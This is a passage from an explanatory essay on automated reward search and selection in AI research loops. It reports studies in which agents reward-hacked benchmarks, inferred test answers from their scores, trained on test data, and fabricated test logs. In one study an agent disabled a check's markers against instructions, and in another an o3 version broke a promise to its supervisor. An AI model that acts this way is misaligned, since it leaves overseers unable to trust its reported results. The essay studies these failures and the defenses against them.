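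r = a · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, so the second term rewards it for doing something it hasn't done lately. With a reward only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward, which had a = 0.147 and b = 0.989, it ate 408.7.

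The novelty term makes up for the bird's poor planning. Singh and colleagues accept that a learner with enough time and full information would do perfectly well with fitness as its reward.

### Why animals have appetites

If natural selection had rewarded animals only for births, the reward would have taught them very little about finding water, because births are rare and come long after most of the behavior that made them possible. Hunger, pain and curiosity give feedback much sooner. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an agent that perfectly understood the world would do best by maximizing its descendants. An agent without that understanding benefits from valuing eating and sex for their own sake.

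This is a closer parallel to AI training than the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw, which compares gradient descent to evolution. Here evolution is the outer loop that selects rewards, and an animal's learning during its lifetime is the inner loop. The mismatch between reward and fitness follows from the learner's limits and doesn't depend on what happened in human history. However, the experiments are very simple. People supplied thirst and novelty as possible ingredients of the reward, and the search chose only the numerical values.

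The reward that made the bird by far the best forager in the corridors could make it forage badly if conditions changed. Suppose a feeder gave it a fresh worm at every step. Eating continuously would earn it 0.147 per step, because the novelty term is zero for an action it has just repeated, while pacing between two empty squares would earn about 0.49. The reward would draw the bird away from unlimited food, much as human appetites stopped tracking reproduction once people had contraception.

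### How a language model writes a reward

In 2010, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* reported evolved reward functions that helped agents learn better than the task's natural reward did. Language models later made it practical to search over rewards written as ordinary code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) took its definition of the problem from Singh and colleagues and used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots.

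GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions, and each is used to train a new agent. A fitness function, such as the share of successful attempts, scores the agents. Software then summarizes how each component of the best reward changed during training. If a penalty stayed at zero, for example, it probably had no effect. GPT-4 gets this summary along with the best reward and writes 16 new versions. A run has five rounds of 16 rewards, and Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, for a total of 400 candidates per task.

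One of their examples is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target angle. The first version adds a reward for the right angle to the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip. As printed, this would pay the hand for keeping its fingers away. The revised version rewards closeness instead and penalizes spinning the object too fast:

reward = 0.5 · rotation + 0.3 · closeness − 0.2 · excess spin

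Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 tasks (83%), with an average improvement of 52%. The comparison was fair to the experts, because they had designed the tasks and the training settings suited their rewards. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the summaries, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

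### Eureka's successors

Later systems mostly change how the search uses its earlier results. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions and combines their code, a method that Sygkounas and colleagues later adapted for update rules. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidates in a tree, so the search can return to a branch that looked weak at first. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes ARBO, a system in which an agent chooses which records to read, including those of failed candidates. ARBO runs the scoring program where the agent cannot access it.

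Gao and colleagues compared rewards on seven robot tasks, on a scale where using fitness as the reward scores 0 and using the human experts' reward scores 1. Li and colleagues measured success rates on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands.

| Source of the reward | Seven robot tasks (Gao) | Ten two-handed tasks (Li) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness itself | 0 | 1.4% |
| Human experts | 1 | not tested |
| Eureka | 2.00 | 79.2% |
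| REvolve | 2.03 | 65.5% |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 70.7% |
| ARBO | not tested | 91.8% |

The advantage over human experts is smaller than it appears from the averages. More than half of RF-Agent's average comes from a single task, opening a cabinet, where the experts' reward was hardly better than fitness. Without that task, RF-Agent averages about 1.34 and Eureka 1.19. The ranking of the search methods also varies between studies. RF-Agent beat Eureka in Gao's tests but lost to it in Li's, which used a different language model. Each team found its own method best, but both found fitness a very poor reward. On the two-handed tasks, fitness gives no credit for partial success, so an agent that never succeeds by luck has nothing to learn from.

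These searches are slow. On Li's two-handed tasks, training with one candidate reward took about an hour on average, and each search tried 128 candidates. The search method made the most difference where feedback was rare. In a simulated power grid, where an agent's score depends on keeping the power on for four weeks, agents trained with ARBO's reward completed more scenarios than those trained with any other, and agents trained with most methods' rewards completed none. In traffic-light control, where the agent gets feedback on delays at every step, all the methods performed about equally.

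In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), the outer loop selects what the agent can observe as well as what it is rewarded for.

### Rewards whose content nobody intended

An automated loop keeps whichever reward function leads to the best benchmark score. If an agent comes to care about the reward it was trained on, as people care about food and comfort, the loop would also be selecting what the agent cares about. It would select that aim for its usefulness in training, though nobody wanted the agent to have it.

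Eureka provides good evidence that searched rewards can differ from what a person would write. Most of its rewards correlated only weakly with the human experts' rewards, especially on hard tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, yet Eureka's agents did much better than those trained on the experts' rewards.

Something similar happened with language models in the software repair search by Chen and colleagues. The reward came to include a bonus of 0.1 for searching the code before editing it and 0.15 for running tests afterwards. The two bonuses were equal at first, but too many attempts tied, so the loop made the testing bonus larger to break the ties, not because anyone had judged testing to be more valuable.

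The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the agent comes to care about its reward. Training can reinforce a behavior without the agent representing the reward. It is unclear what it would mean for a small network that moves a robot hand to care about closeness or spin. The assumption is more plausible for a language model that can reason about how it is scored. But the bird's reward would mislead it at the feeder even if it cared about nothing, as long as it had learned to act in ways that earn that reward.

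The theory also gives some reason for optimism. If the best reward differs from fitness because learners are limited, it should be closer to fitness for more capable learners. An AI that understood its task well might need no bonus for running tests. Without that bonus, its reward would be closer to the metric, but the metric itself may poorly reflect what people want.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own fitness functions. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report that agents trained on rewards from systems like Eureka reach the final goal but often fail to follow the instructions for getting there. They used a model that can interpret images to watch the agents' behavior and revise the reward code. Agents trained on the revised rewards followed instructions much better, with similar success rates.

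### Reading, editing and restricting the code

A reward function is usually a short program, so people can read and edit it directly. Any programmer could spot the mistake in the first version of the robot hand's reward and correct it before training begins. This is a major difference from evolution, because nobody can find the part of a genome that makes thirst unpleasant and halve its effect.

People can also steer the search in plain language. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summaries with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. GPT-4 revised the reward in response, and the humanoid trained on the revised reward ran a little more slowly but with a safer, more stable gait. A large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred this gait to that of the humanoid trained on Eureka's original best reward.

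Other systems restrict what the language model may write. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a programmer specifies the task reward and the model may only add terms for the user's stated preferences. *EvoNav* (2026), which searches for robot navigation rewards, requires every candidate to fit a standard code template and evaluates it on several metrics.

A stricter rule would allow only additions that provably leave the best behavior unchanged. These are known as shaping rewards, and they have the form

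r_new = r + γ · Φ(s_next) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is any score for how promising a situation looks and γ is the discount for delay. An agent that gains by walking towards food gives the gain back if it walks away again, so it can't profit by going round in circles. This rule would keep the search from changing the goal, but it would also exclude some of the most useful rewards. Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of shaping fades as the agent learns, whereas their bird has to keep exploring all its life. Its novelty reward works because it permanently changes what the bird does.

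Another limit is that readable reward code shows only what training rewarded, not what the agent learned from it. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) notes that a system like Eureka still produces a set of weights. Li and colleagues warn that an agent may score highly through unnatural movements, which their system would miss because it takes only text and numbers as input.

Reward code may also depend on a language model, whose criteria nobody can read. In Chen's software repair reward, passing the hidden tests is worth 1.0, and the agent can earn up to 0.1 more for following its instructions, as judged by another language model. A person can easily change the 0.1, but can only find out what the other model scores highly by testing it.

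## When the search raises the score without improving the recipe

A trial's score can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of its recipe. The score is really a sum:

score = merit + luck + local fit + interference

Developers want to improve a recipe's merit, but its score also includes error from luck, local fit and interference. Luck is whatever would change if the experiment were repeated, such as the effect of the random starting weights. Local fit is an advantage that depends on some peculiarity of one dataset or model. Interference corrupts the measurement, for example by letting a model train on the test answers.

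Different checks expose luck, local fit and interference. A gain from luck disappears when someone repeats the run with a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices. A gain from local fit remains with a new seed but disappears on a sufficiently different dataset. A gain from interference can remain in both cases, because a recipe that tampers with the scoring code will score well on any dataset that uses the code. All interference is reward hacking, and so is pursuing luck or local fit instead of a better recipe.

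Luck and local fit have counterparts in nature. Harmful genes can spread by chance in a small population, and a species can adapt to a single island. Interference has no obvious counterpart, because natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal actually leaves, and there is no separate score to tamper with. Breeders and research loops both rely on a measurement, which can be wrong.

### How selection collects error

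The keep-or-drop rule uses only the sum. Assume again that merit and error are independent and normally distributed, now with standard deviations σ_m and σ_e. A winner whose score is i standard deviations above the average then has, on average,

extra merit = i · σ_m² / √(σ_m² + σ_e²)

extra error = i · σ_e² / √(σ_m² + σ_e²)

The merit and error in the winner's lead both grow in proportion to the selection strength, i. Error's share of that lead rises as agents use up the good ideas and σ_m shrinks. Once σ_m is half of σ_e, error makes up 80% of the lead.

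Dropping every trial that looks worse adds a bias even when there is only one trial per round. If a change makes the recipe one unit worse and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one unit, the loop keeps the change about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 units, so the log shows an average gain of about half a unit even though the recipe got one unit worse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this kind of overstatement in loops where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. These loops change a prompt instead of a training recipe, but they keep changes by the same rule. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small, fixed set of questions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending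 on the model and task. When the loop selected on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 questions that were not used for selection. When it selected on 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

For the later changes, the measured gains exceeded the real ones by less than the simple theory predicts. One likely reason is that a version kept partly by luck has an inflated score, which later versions have to beat. This keeps out some bad changes, though it may also keep out good ones. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting changes, and none did better than the simple rule over whole runs.

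*Winning by Peeking* (2026), a retraction of sorts, describes a random search over standard models that appeared to beat two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 datasets, with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The search's reported result was the best of dozens of scores on the test data, while the other systems had one score each. The search had also run for more than twice as long as AutoGluon. After both problems were corrected, the search's headline figure fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer differed significantly from either system. Even a very small p-value does not rule out a bias that affects every dataset.

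The usual formula for how much luck inflates the best of many scores overstated the actual bias about fivefold. Candidates tested on the same rows of data share most of their errors, and a shared error doesn't change which candidate wins. The formula assumes independent errors, so it overestimates the bias in many research loops.

Luck is also the easiest error to reduce, because it affects scores less on a bigger test. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much the score rises when a researcher trains with several seeds and reports only the best result. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, reporting the best of 10 seeds added 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 added 0.026. The effect almost disappeared in datasets of 5,000 examples.

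Even when a program's gain is real, the idea behind it may get too much credit. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) examines sets of programs that implement the same idea. In a typical case, twelve programs scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on the same 160 questions, a difference of two questions. Reusing the winning program is safe enough, but recommending the idea requires evidence from new programs that implement it. This matters when a loop passes a written lineage to later agents, because they inherit the hypothesis as well as the code.

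### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Luck, local fit and interference all occurred in the Anthropic experiment on weak supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a research problem that stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A weak model labels the training data, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to end up much better than the weak one. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat answers was better.

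The measure is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 0.75.

The teacher had about half a billion parameters and the student four billion, small enough for each training run to take less than two hours. Two people spent a week tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, but they shared findings and code.

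The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data, but no fixed procedure. When they left out these directions for comparison, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that these agents made much less progress but still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had.

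Many of the methods were sensible. One trained on only half of the examples, mainly those whose weak labels agreed with how the strong model grouped similar texts, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Another reached 0.93, partly by using evolution strategies to favor students that gave the same verdict when the two answers were swapped.

The 0.97 is less reliable than it looks. Wen and colleagues kept the test labels out of the sandboxes and call the test held-out, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score each time, so the search was optimizing the test score. They acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set.

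Transfer to other datasets is better evidence. The researchers applied the best method to mathematics and coding, retuning its settings but changing nothing else. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about double the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much poorer for code.

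In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, a method from the search gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This is weak evidence against the agents' best work. Anthropic describes the method as the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 in the search. They also tried only one simple way of reading out the model's preferences and suspect a better one would have helped. Still, they say the agents tend to exploit structures specific to the data and models they work with, so at least some of the 0.97 probably came from fitting that particular setup.

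The agents also engaged in reward hacking, including by finding shortcuts in the datasets. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so a method could score well without using the weak teacher. In an extreme case, an agent repeatedly trained with many seeds, picked the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next. Agents also worked out some of the test answers from how the score changed with their submissions.

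The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. A cap on submissions worked only when it was extremely tight, at around ten across hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks reappeared. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. They had also run the main search on chat because it was harder to game than mathematics or coding. The transfer results still have some value as evidence, because a method developed on chat and carried over unchanged was not built around the shortcuts in the other two datasets.

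### Training for a single benchmark

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom and a narrower target. An agent gets a raw language model, a benchmark and ten hours on one high-end GPU, and has to raise the model's score by post-training it. It starts without code or data. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions or submit a different model. A language model checks the agent's work afterwards, and a run it flags gets only the raw model's score.

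Across four models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The raw models scored 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Raw models often fail because they give their answers in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, they scored 18.1%. The agent's score is about three times the raw models' original score, but only about five points higher than their score with examples.

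Agents did beat the developers on some individual benchmarks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to 89% on a test of function calling, in which a model turns a request into a correctly formatted command. Google's version scored 67%, but Google was building a general assistant, while the agent was training the model for one test. The agent often trained on that benchmark's test questions, apparently by mistake, because the published dataset labels them as training data. The checker presumably cleared the run that reached 89%, since a flagged run would have received the raw model's score.

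When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, the checker raised 23 flags for contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. Some agents copied the questions directly and others disguised them as examples of their own. One agent, after repeated failures, submitted a ready-made model from the developer.

Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. The evidence for a general link is weak, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and received no flags, and the checker can miss exploits.

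*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes opportunities to cheat, whereas those in *PostTrainBench* arose by accident. In one task, each row of data belongs to a source such as a user, and every user has a fixed offset that nothing else in the data can predict. The same users appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a user's average in the training data instead of learning the general relationship. This gives no advantage on a hidden test that contains only new users.

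Seven agents exploited the planted shortcuts in 57.1% of runs. Calling all of this cheating is a little harsh, because the instructions in half of the runs asked for the best public score and did not mention such shortcuts. But an explicit rule against them lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of that drop came from one agent, GPT-5.4. In most of the runs where agents used a shortcut, they had also shown that they recognized the problem. Larger datasets lowered the rate more than the rule did, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because honest methods work better with more data.

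### A perfect score from a disabled check

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and working methods but not its underlying language model. The search started with one agent and stored every later version that could still edit code. Versions with high scores and few offspring were the most likely to become parents. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the original.

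Much of that gain reflected a better agent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The evolved agent also scored 28.9% on a different coding benchmark, about double the original's 14.2%. An agent evolved on that second benchmark improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a separate experiment in which the language model sometimes made up a log of tests it had never run during long sessions. The system later took the fake log as proof that its code worked. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault in itself. They had software attach special markers to every real use of a tool, and a check then searched the model's own text for those markers. A marker there meant that the model was imitating a tool instead of using it.

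One version scored 1.67 out of 2 legitimately, after its ancestors had tried measures such as deleting imaginary tool results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes, but it did so by removing the markers that the check looked for, against explicit instructions, and the fault remained. A rule that keeps the highest score would have picked this version over the legitimate one.

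The agent could not read the checking code. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of hacking more frequent when the agent could read this code. But hiding the code was not enough, because the agent could edit the records that the check depended on. People caught the problem because the archive preserved every change.

The formulas for merit and error assume that error is random, with a fixed spread. That assumption fails for an agent that can work out where its score comes from, because the agent can deliberately choose recipes whose error raises their score. Informed proposals help a research loop improve recipes more efficiently than blind variation does, but they can also help it find flaws in the metric more efficiently.

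### Defenses and their limits

One defense is to put the scoring code where agents can't alter it. In the loop that Ning and colleagues built, an agent could write files only in its own folder and submit trials only through a single tool. This prevents an agent from editing the scoring code, but the agent can still learn about the test answers from the scores it receives. Anthropic's agents recovered test answers this way that they had never been given. Developers could return scores less often or round them, but agents also need that feedback to find better recipes.

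Repeated runs help separate real improvements from lucky seeds. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a loop that first measures how much the metric varies between seeds. It then reruns the winner with new seeds and counts the gain only if the average beats the baseline by at least twice that variation. The compute needed for the repeats makes this hard to do with large models.

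Setting questions aside takes fewer resources. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current versions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain. A single estimate could still be off by about 6 points, so 64 questions are enough to judge progress over many loops but nearly useless for deciding whether to keep one small change.

Using several datasets during the search, as Wen and colleagues recommend, reduces how much a method can gain by fitting just one of them. But the same shortcut can work on several datasets. Their mathematics and coding tests included problems that came from other sources or were harder than those in training, and methods that exploited patterns in the data succeeded on these too. Wen and colleagues therefore also recommend testing ideas on entirely new datasets.

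If developers reject a recipe because of its result on a held-out test and send the agents back to search, the test becomes part of the selection and is no longer independent. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new tests, and agents are not yet good at making them unaided. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent at Meta build benchmarks for other research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on the benchmark that the agent designed alone, so it was far too easy. Opus 5 scored 65.9% on another, built with detailed human direction. Reviews by a language model showed that the files supplied with one draft's tasks revealed the answers.

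Held-out tests may also add little to hack detection if a language model is already reading the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching reward hacking on programming problems. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests improved on it only minimally. Research projects seem harder to check. The Meta team also built HackBench, which tests whether research agents can locate a hack, and current agents did not do this well enough. Checking one short program for a hack is probably much easier than finding the hack in days of experiments.

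## What selection does to traits nobody measures

Even when a recipe's gain survives every check for luck, local fit and interference, the recipe may also have changed the model in ways the metric doesn't measure. Suppose a new mix of training data raises a benchmark score and also makes the model more likely to agree with whatever its user suggests. The loop keeps the recipe because of the score, and the added agreeableness is kept too. Darwin warned that a breeder who keeps selecting for one peculiarity will "almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure".

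### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing the parents only for tameness. Within a few generations, foxes in his population also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the foxes as a warning about language models, where the extra traits might be more harmful.

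Traits can be inherited together because one gene affects several of them, or because two genes sit so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit both. Training recipes can link a model's behaviors in similar ways. A single change, such as a bigger reward for passing tests, may alter several behaviors. An agent may also make two unrelated edits in one trial, and the loop then keeps or drops them together.

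The fox experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and colleagues traced Belyaev's animals to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century. Tame foxes and spotted foxes existed there decades before the experiment, so selection for tameness did not create the spots. A trait can also become common by chance in a small breeding population.

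A trait doesn't have to be new to spread with a recipe, so the spots already present in the Canadian foxes don't undermine the comparison. Chance is a bigger problem. A second population bred for tameness should also get floppy ears if the two traits are genetically linked. But if the ears spread by chance, the second population could end up with something else, and nobody could predict the side effects of selection from the trait being selected for.

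### The arithmetic of side effects

The Price equation applies to any trait of a recipe, whether or not anyone selected for it:

Δz̄ = [Cov(f, z) + E(f · δ)] / f̄

As before, z is the trait's level in one recipe, f is the number of later trials that build on it, and δ is the average change in the trait from the recipe to those trials.

Suppose four recipes produce models that give in to a user's wrong suggestion 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the time, an average of 7%. The recipes have 0, 1, 1 and 2 successors, so the covariance between this rate and the number of successors is 1.5 points. If each successor's model gives in half a point less often than its parent's, the second term is −0.5 points, and the new average is 7 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 8%. The equation holds for any numbers because it only rearranges the definition of an average, so it doesn't explain why the more compliant recipes had more successors.

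To estimate a side effect in advance, breeders use the formula for correlated response:

CR = i · a · r · σ

CR is the change in the side trait after one round of selection on something else. The selection strength i and the accuracy a are the same as in the breeder's equation. The new term, r, is the correlation among the candidates between true merit and the inherited part of the side trait, and σ is now the standard deviation of that inherited part.

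Suppose a loop picks the best of 100 trials (i = 2.51) and half of the variance in scores is error (a = 0.71). If the rate of giving in has a standard deviation of 2 points across recipes and r is 0.3, the rate rises by about 1.1 points per round, or about 11 points over ten rounds. If r were −0.3, the rate would fall just as fast, and nobody would notice either change.

The formula assumes a roughly linear relationship between the two traits, and the projection over ten rounds also assumes that r and σ stay the same. They usually change, because selection reduces the variation it acts on.

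### Traits that spread while a model trains

Soubki and colleagues derived a version of the Price equation for reinforcement learning. The population consists of the answers a model might give, and an update makes some more probable and others less:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω · Δs)

T is the average level of the trait across the model's answers, and s is its level in one answer. The weight ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before, so it averages 1. The last term covers any change Δs in the trait's level in the same answer. This term is zero for a trait that shows in the text, because a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

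In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Across training runs, they varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%. They then tested each model on questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether its answer changed when the suggestion did.

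Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. When the training suggestions were absent or right at most 25% of the time, changing the suggestion had almost no effect. The covariance accounted for the measured change to within 0.033 in every condition.

That close match is expected, because the change in the trait can be calculated directly from the probabilities before and after an update, and the equation must give the same result apart from sampling error. Soubki and colleagues therefore call the equation an accounting mechanism and say that forecasts would need further assumptions.

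Following suggestions also helped models earn reward, so it is a weak example of a trait that merely accompanies success. The questions had four options, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, and a model that is bad at arithmetic earns more reward by doing so. The paper's opening example has the same problem. It presents the male widowbird's long tail as a trait that merely accompanies fitness, but in the experiment it cites, males whose tails were lengthened with glued-on feathers had more success with females.

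In a second experiment, which came closer to a forecast, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. Before training, five of the features correlated positively with reward, five negatively and five hardly at all. During training, the first group generally became more active, the second generally became less active, and the third stayed near its starting level overall. The early correlations indicated the direction of the change but not its size. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model kept improving at mathematics after that.

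They measured these features in a layer that training could not alter, so the Δs term had to be zero. Ordinary training may change how a model represents a concept, and a fixed measurement would then no longer measure that concept.

### Why varied training could favor seeking reward

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It aims to find which pressures favor misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of treating the symptoms. The team reports verifying the decomposition in experiments across different training pipelines and models.

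The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is seeking reward, in which the model works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward and does that.

A simplified calculation shows how training across many environments can favor reward-seeking over narrow tricks. Suppose every successful use of a strategy multiplies its weight in the model's choices by 1.01. A narrow trick starts with a weight of 1 and reward-seeking with 0.001. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, both have grown about 21,000-fold, and the trick is still a thousand times as common. If the 1,000 updates are instead spread evenly over 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only ten updates and grows by about 10%. Reward-seeking gets all 1,000 and ends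 up roughly 19 times as common as the trick in any one environment. This assumes that both strategies always succeed and that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the rest.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model, reached the same conclusion. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

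The prediction about variety is derived from the decomposition, but evidence that the decomposition accounts for changes in traits is not yet evidence for that prediction. A direct test would train the same model twice with the same amount of compute, once on few environments and once on many, and compare the results.

The argument also applies to good strategies. Doing what the user wants works in every environment too, as long as the grader rewards it. Reward-seeking earns more only where the grader is wrong. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including outside the domains used for training. The side effects of training can evidently be good, and variety in the environments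 may spread whichever general strategy the rewards support.

### Early and late versions of o3

It is hard to tell from behavior whether a model seeks reward, because a model that serves its grader and one that serves its users act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell these models apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as company style guides and transcripts of staff meetings. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing a list in Python and users prefer another, while in the second copy's documents these preferences are reversed. Each copy was trained on about 20 million tokens of this material.

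With f for a coding style, G for the grader and D for the opposing party, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

where R is the share of the copy's programs that use style f. If 70% of the first copy's programs use it and 30% of the second's, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A copy that followed users would give a negative gap.

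The documents need to describe the two parties as opposed. In early attempts they described only one party, and the models assumed that the others agreed with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership endorsed the law.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. The opposing party was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow from early to late versions, though more strongly in some evaluations than in others. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

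They also tried a higher-stakes conflict, in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without it. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other set taught the reverse. The figures are the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
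|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents, so its behavior changed much only when it believed the grader rewards honesty, and then it was honest. Its own developers' supposed wishes had little effect.

The measure passed several checks. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly identified the party each copy had been trained to please. A version that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a second reward-hacking model, which had learned the habit less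 strongly, shifted far less.

This is good evidence that grader-following grew during that run, but the finding may not extend to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the original result, because Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways.

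The links between other traits also vary. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* contrasts two studies of models that learned to hack their rewards. Anthropic's models became misaligned on every test its researchers tried, including sabotage. When a group at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with open models, they consistently learned to hack but did not consistently become misaligned. The r in the correlated-response formula depends on the particular model and its training, so a value measured in one laboratory may be wrong in another.

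Unmeasured traits can change without any sign in the metric. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models in four controlled environments learned to appear safe only in test-like situations or to overstate their confidence. In some cases the ordinary score stayed level or rose while these shortcuts became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training, so a research loop that starts new trials from earlier models could pass them on.

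### A simulated population of models

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models selection between AI models instead of within one. Each AI model is a set of beliefs. A belief has a signal, which is how good it looks on an alignment test, and a true value, which is how much good it does. Beliefs with a positive signal and a negative true value count as deceptive. A model's score F is the average signal of the beliefs that the test brings out, and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where β sets the selection pressure. True value has no direct effect on which models reproduce.

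In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies and beliefs come from a normal distribution, with a correlation ρ between signal and value. The share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

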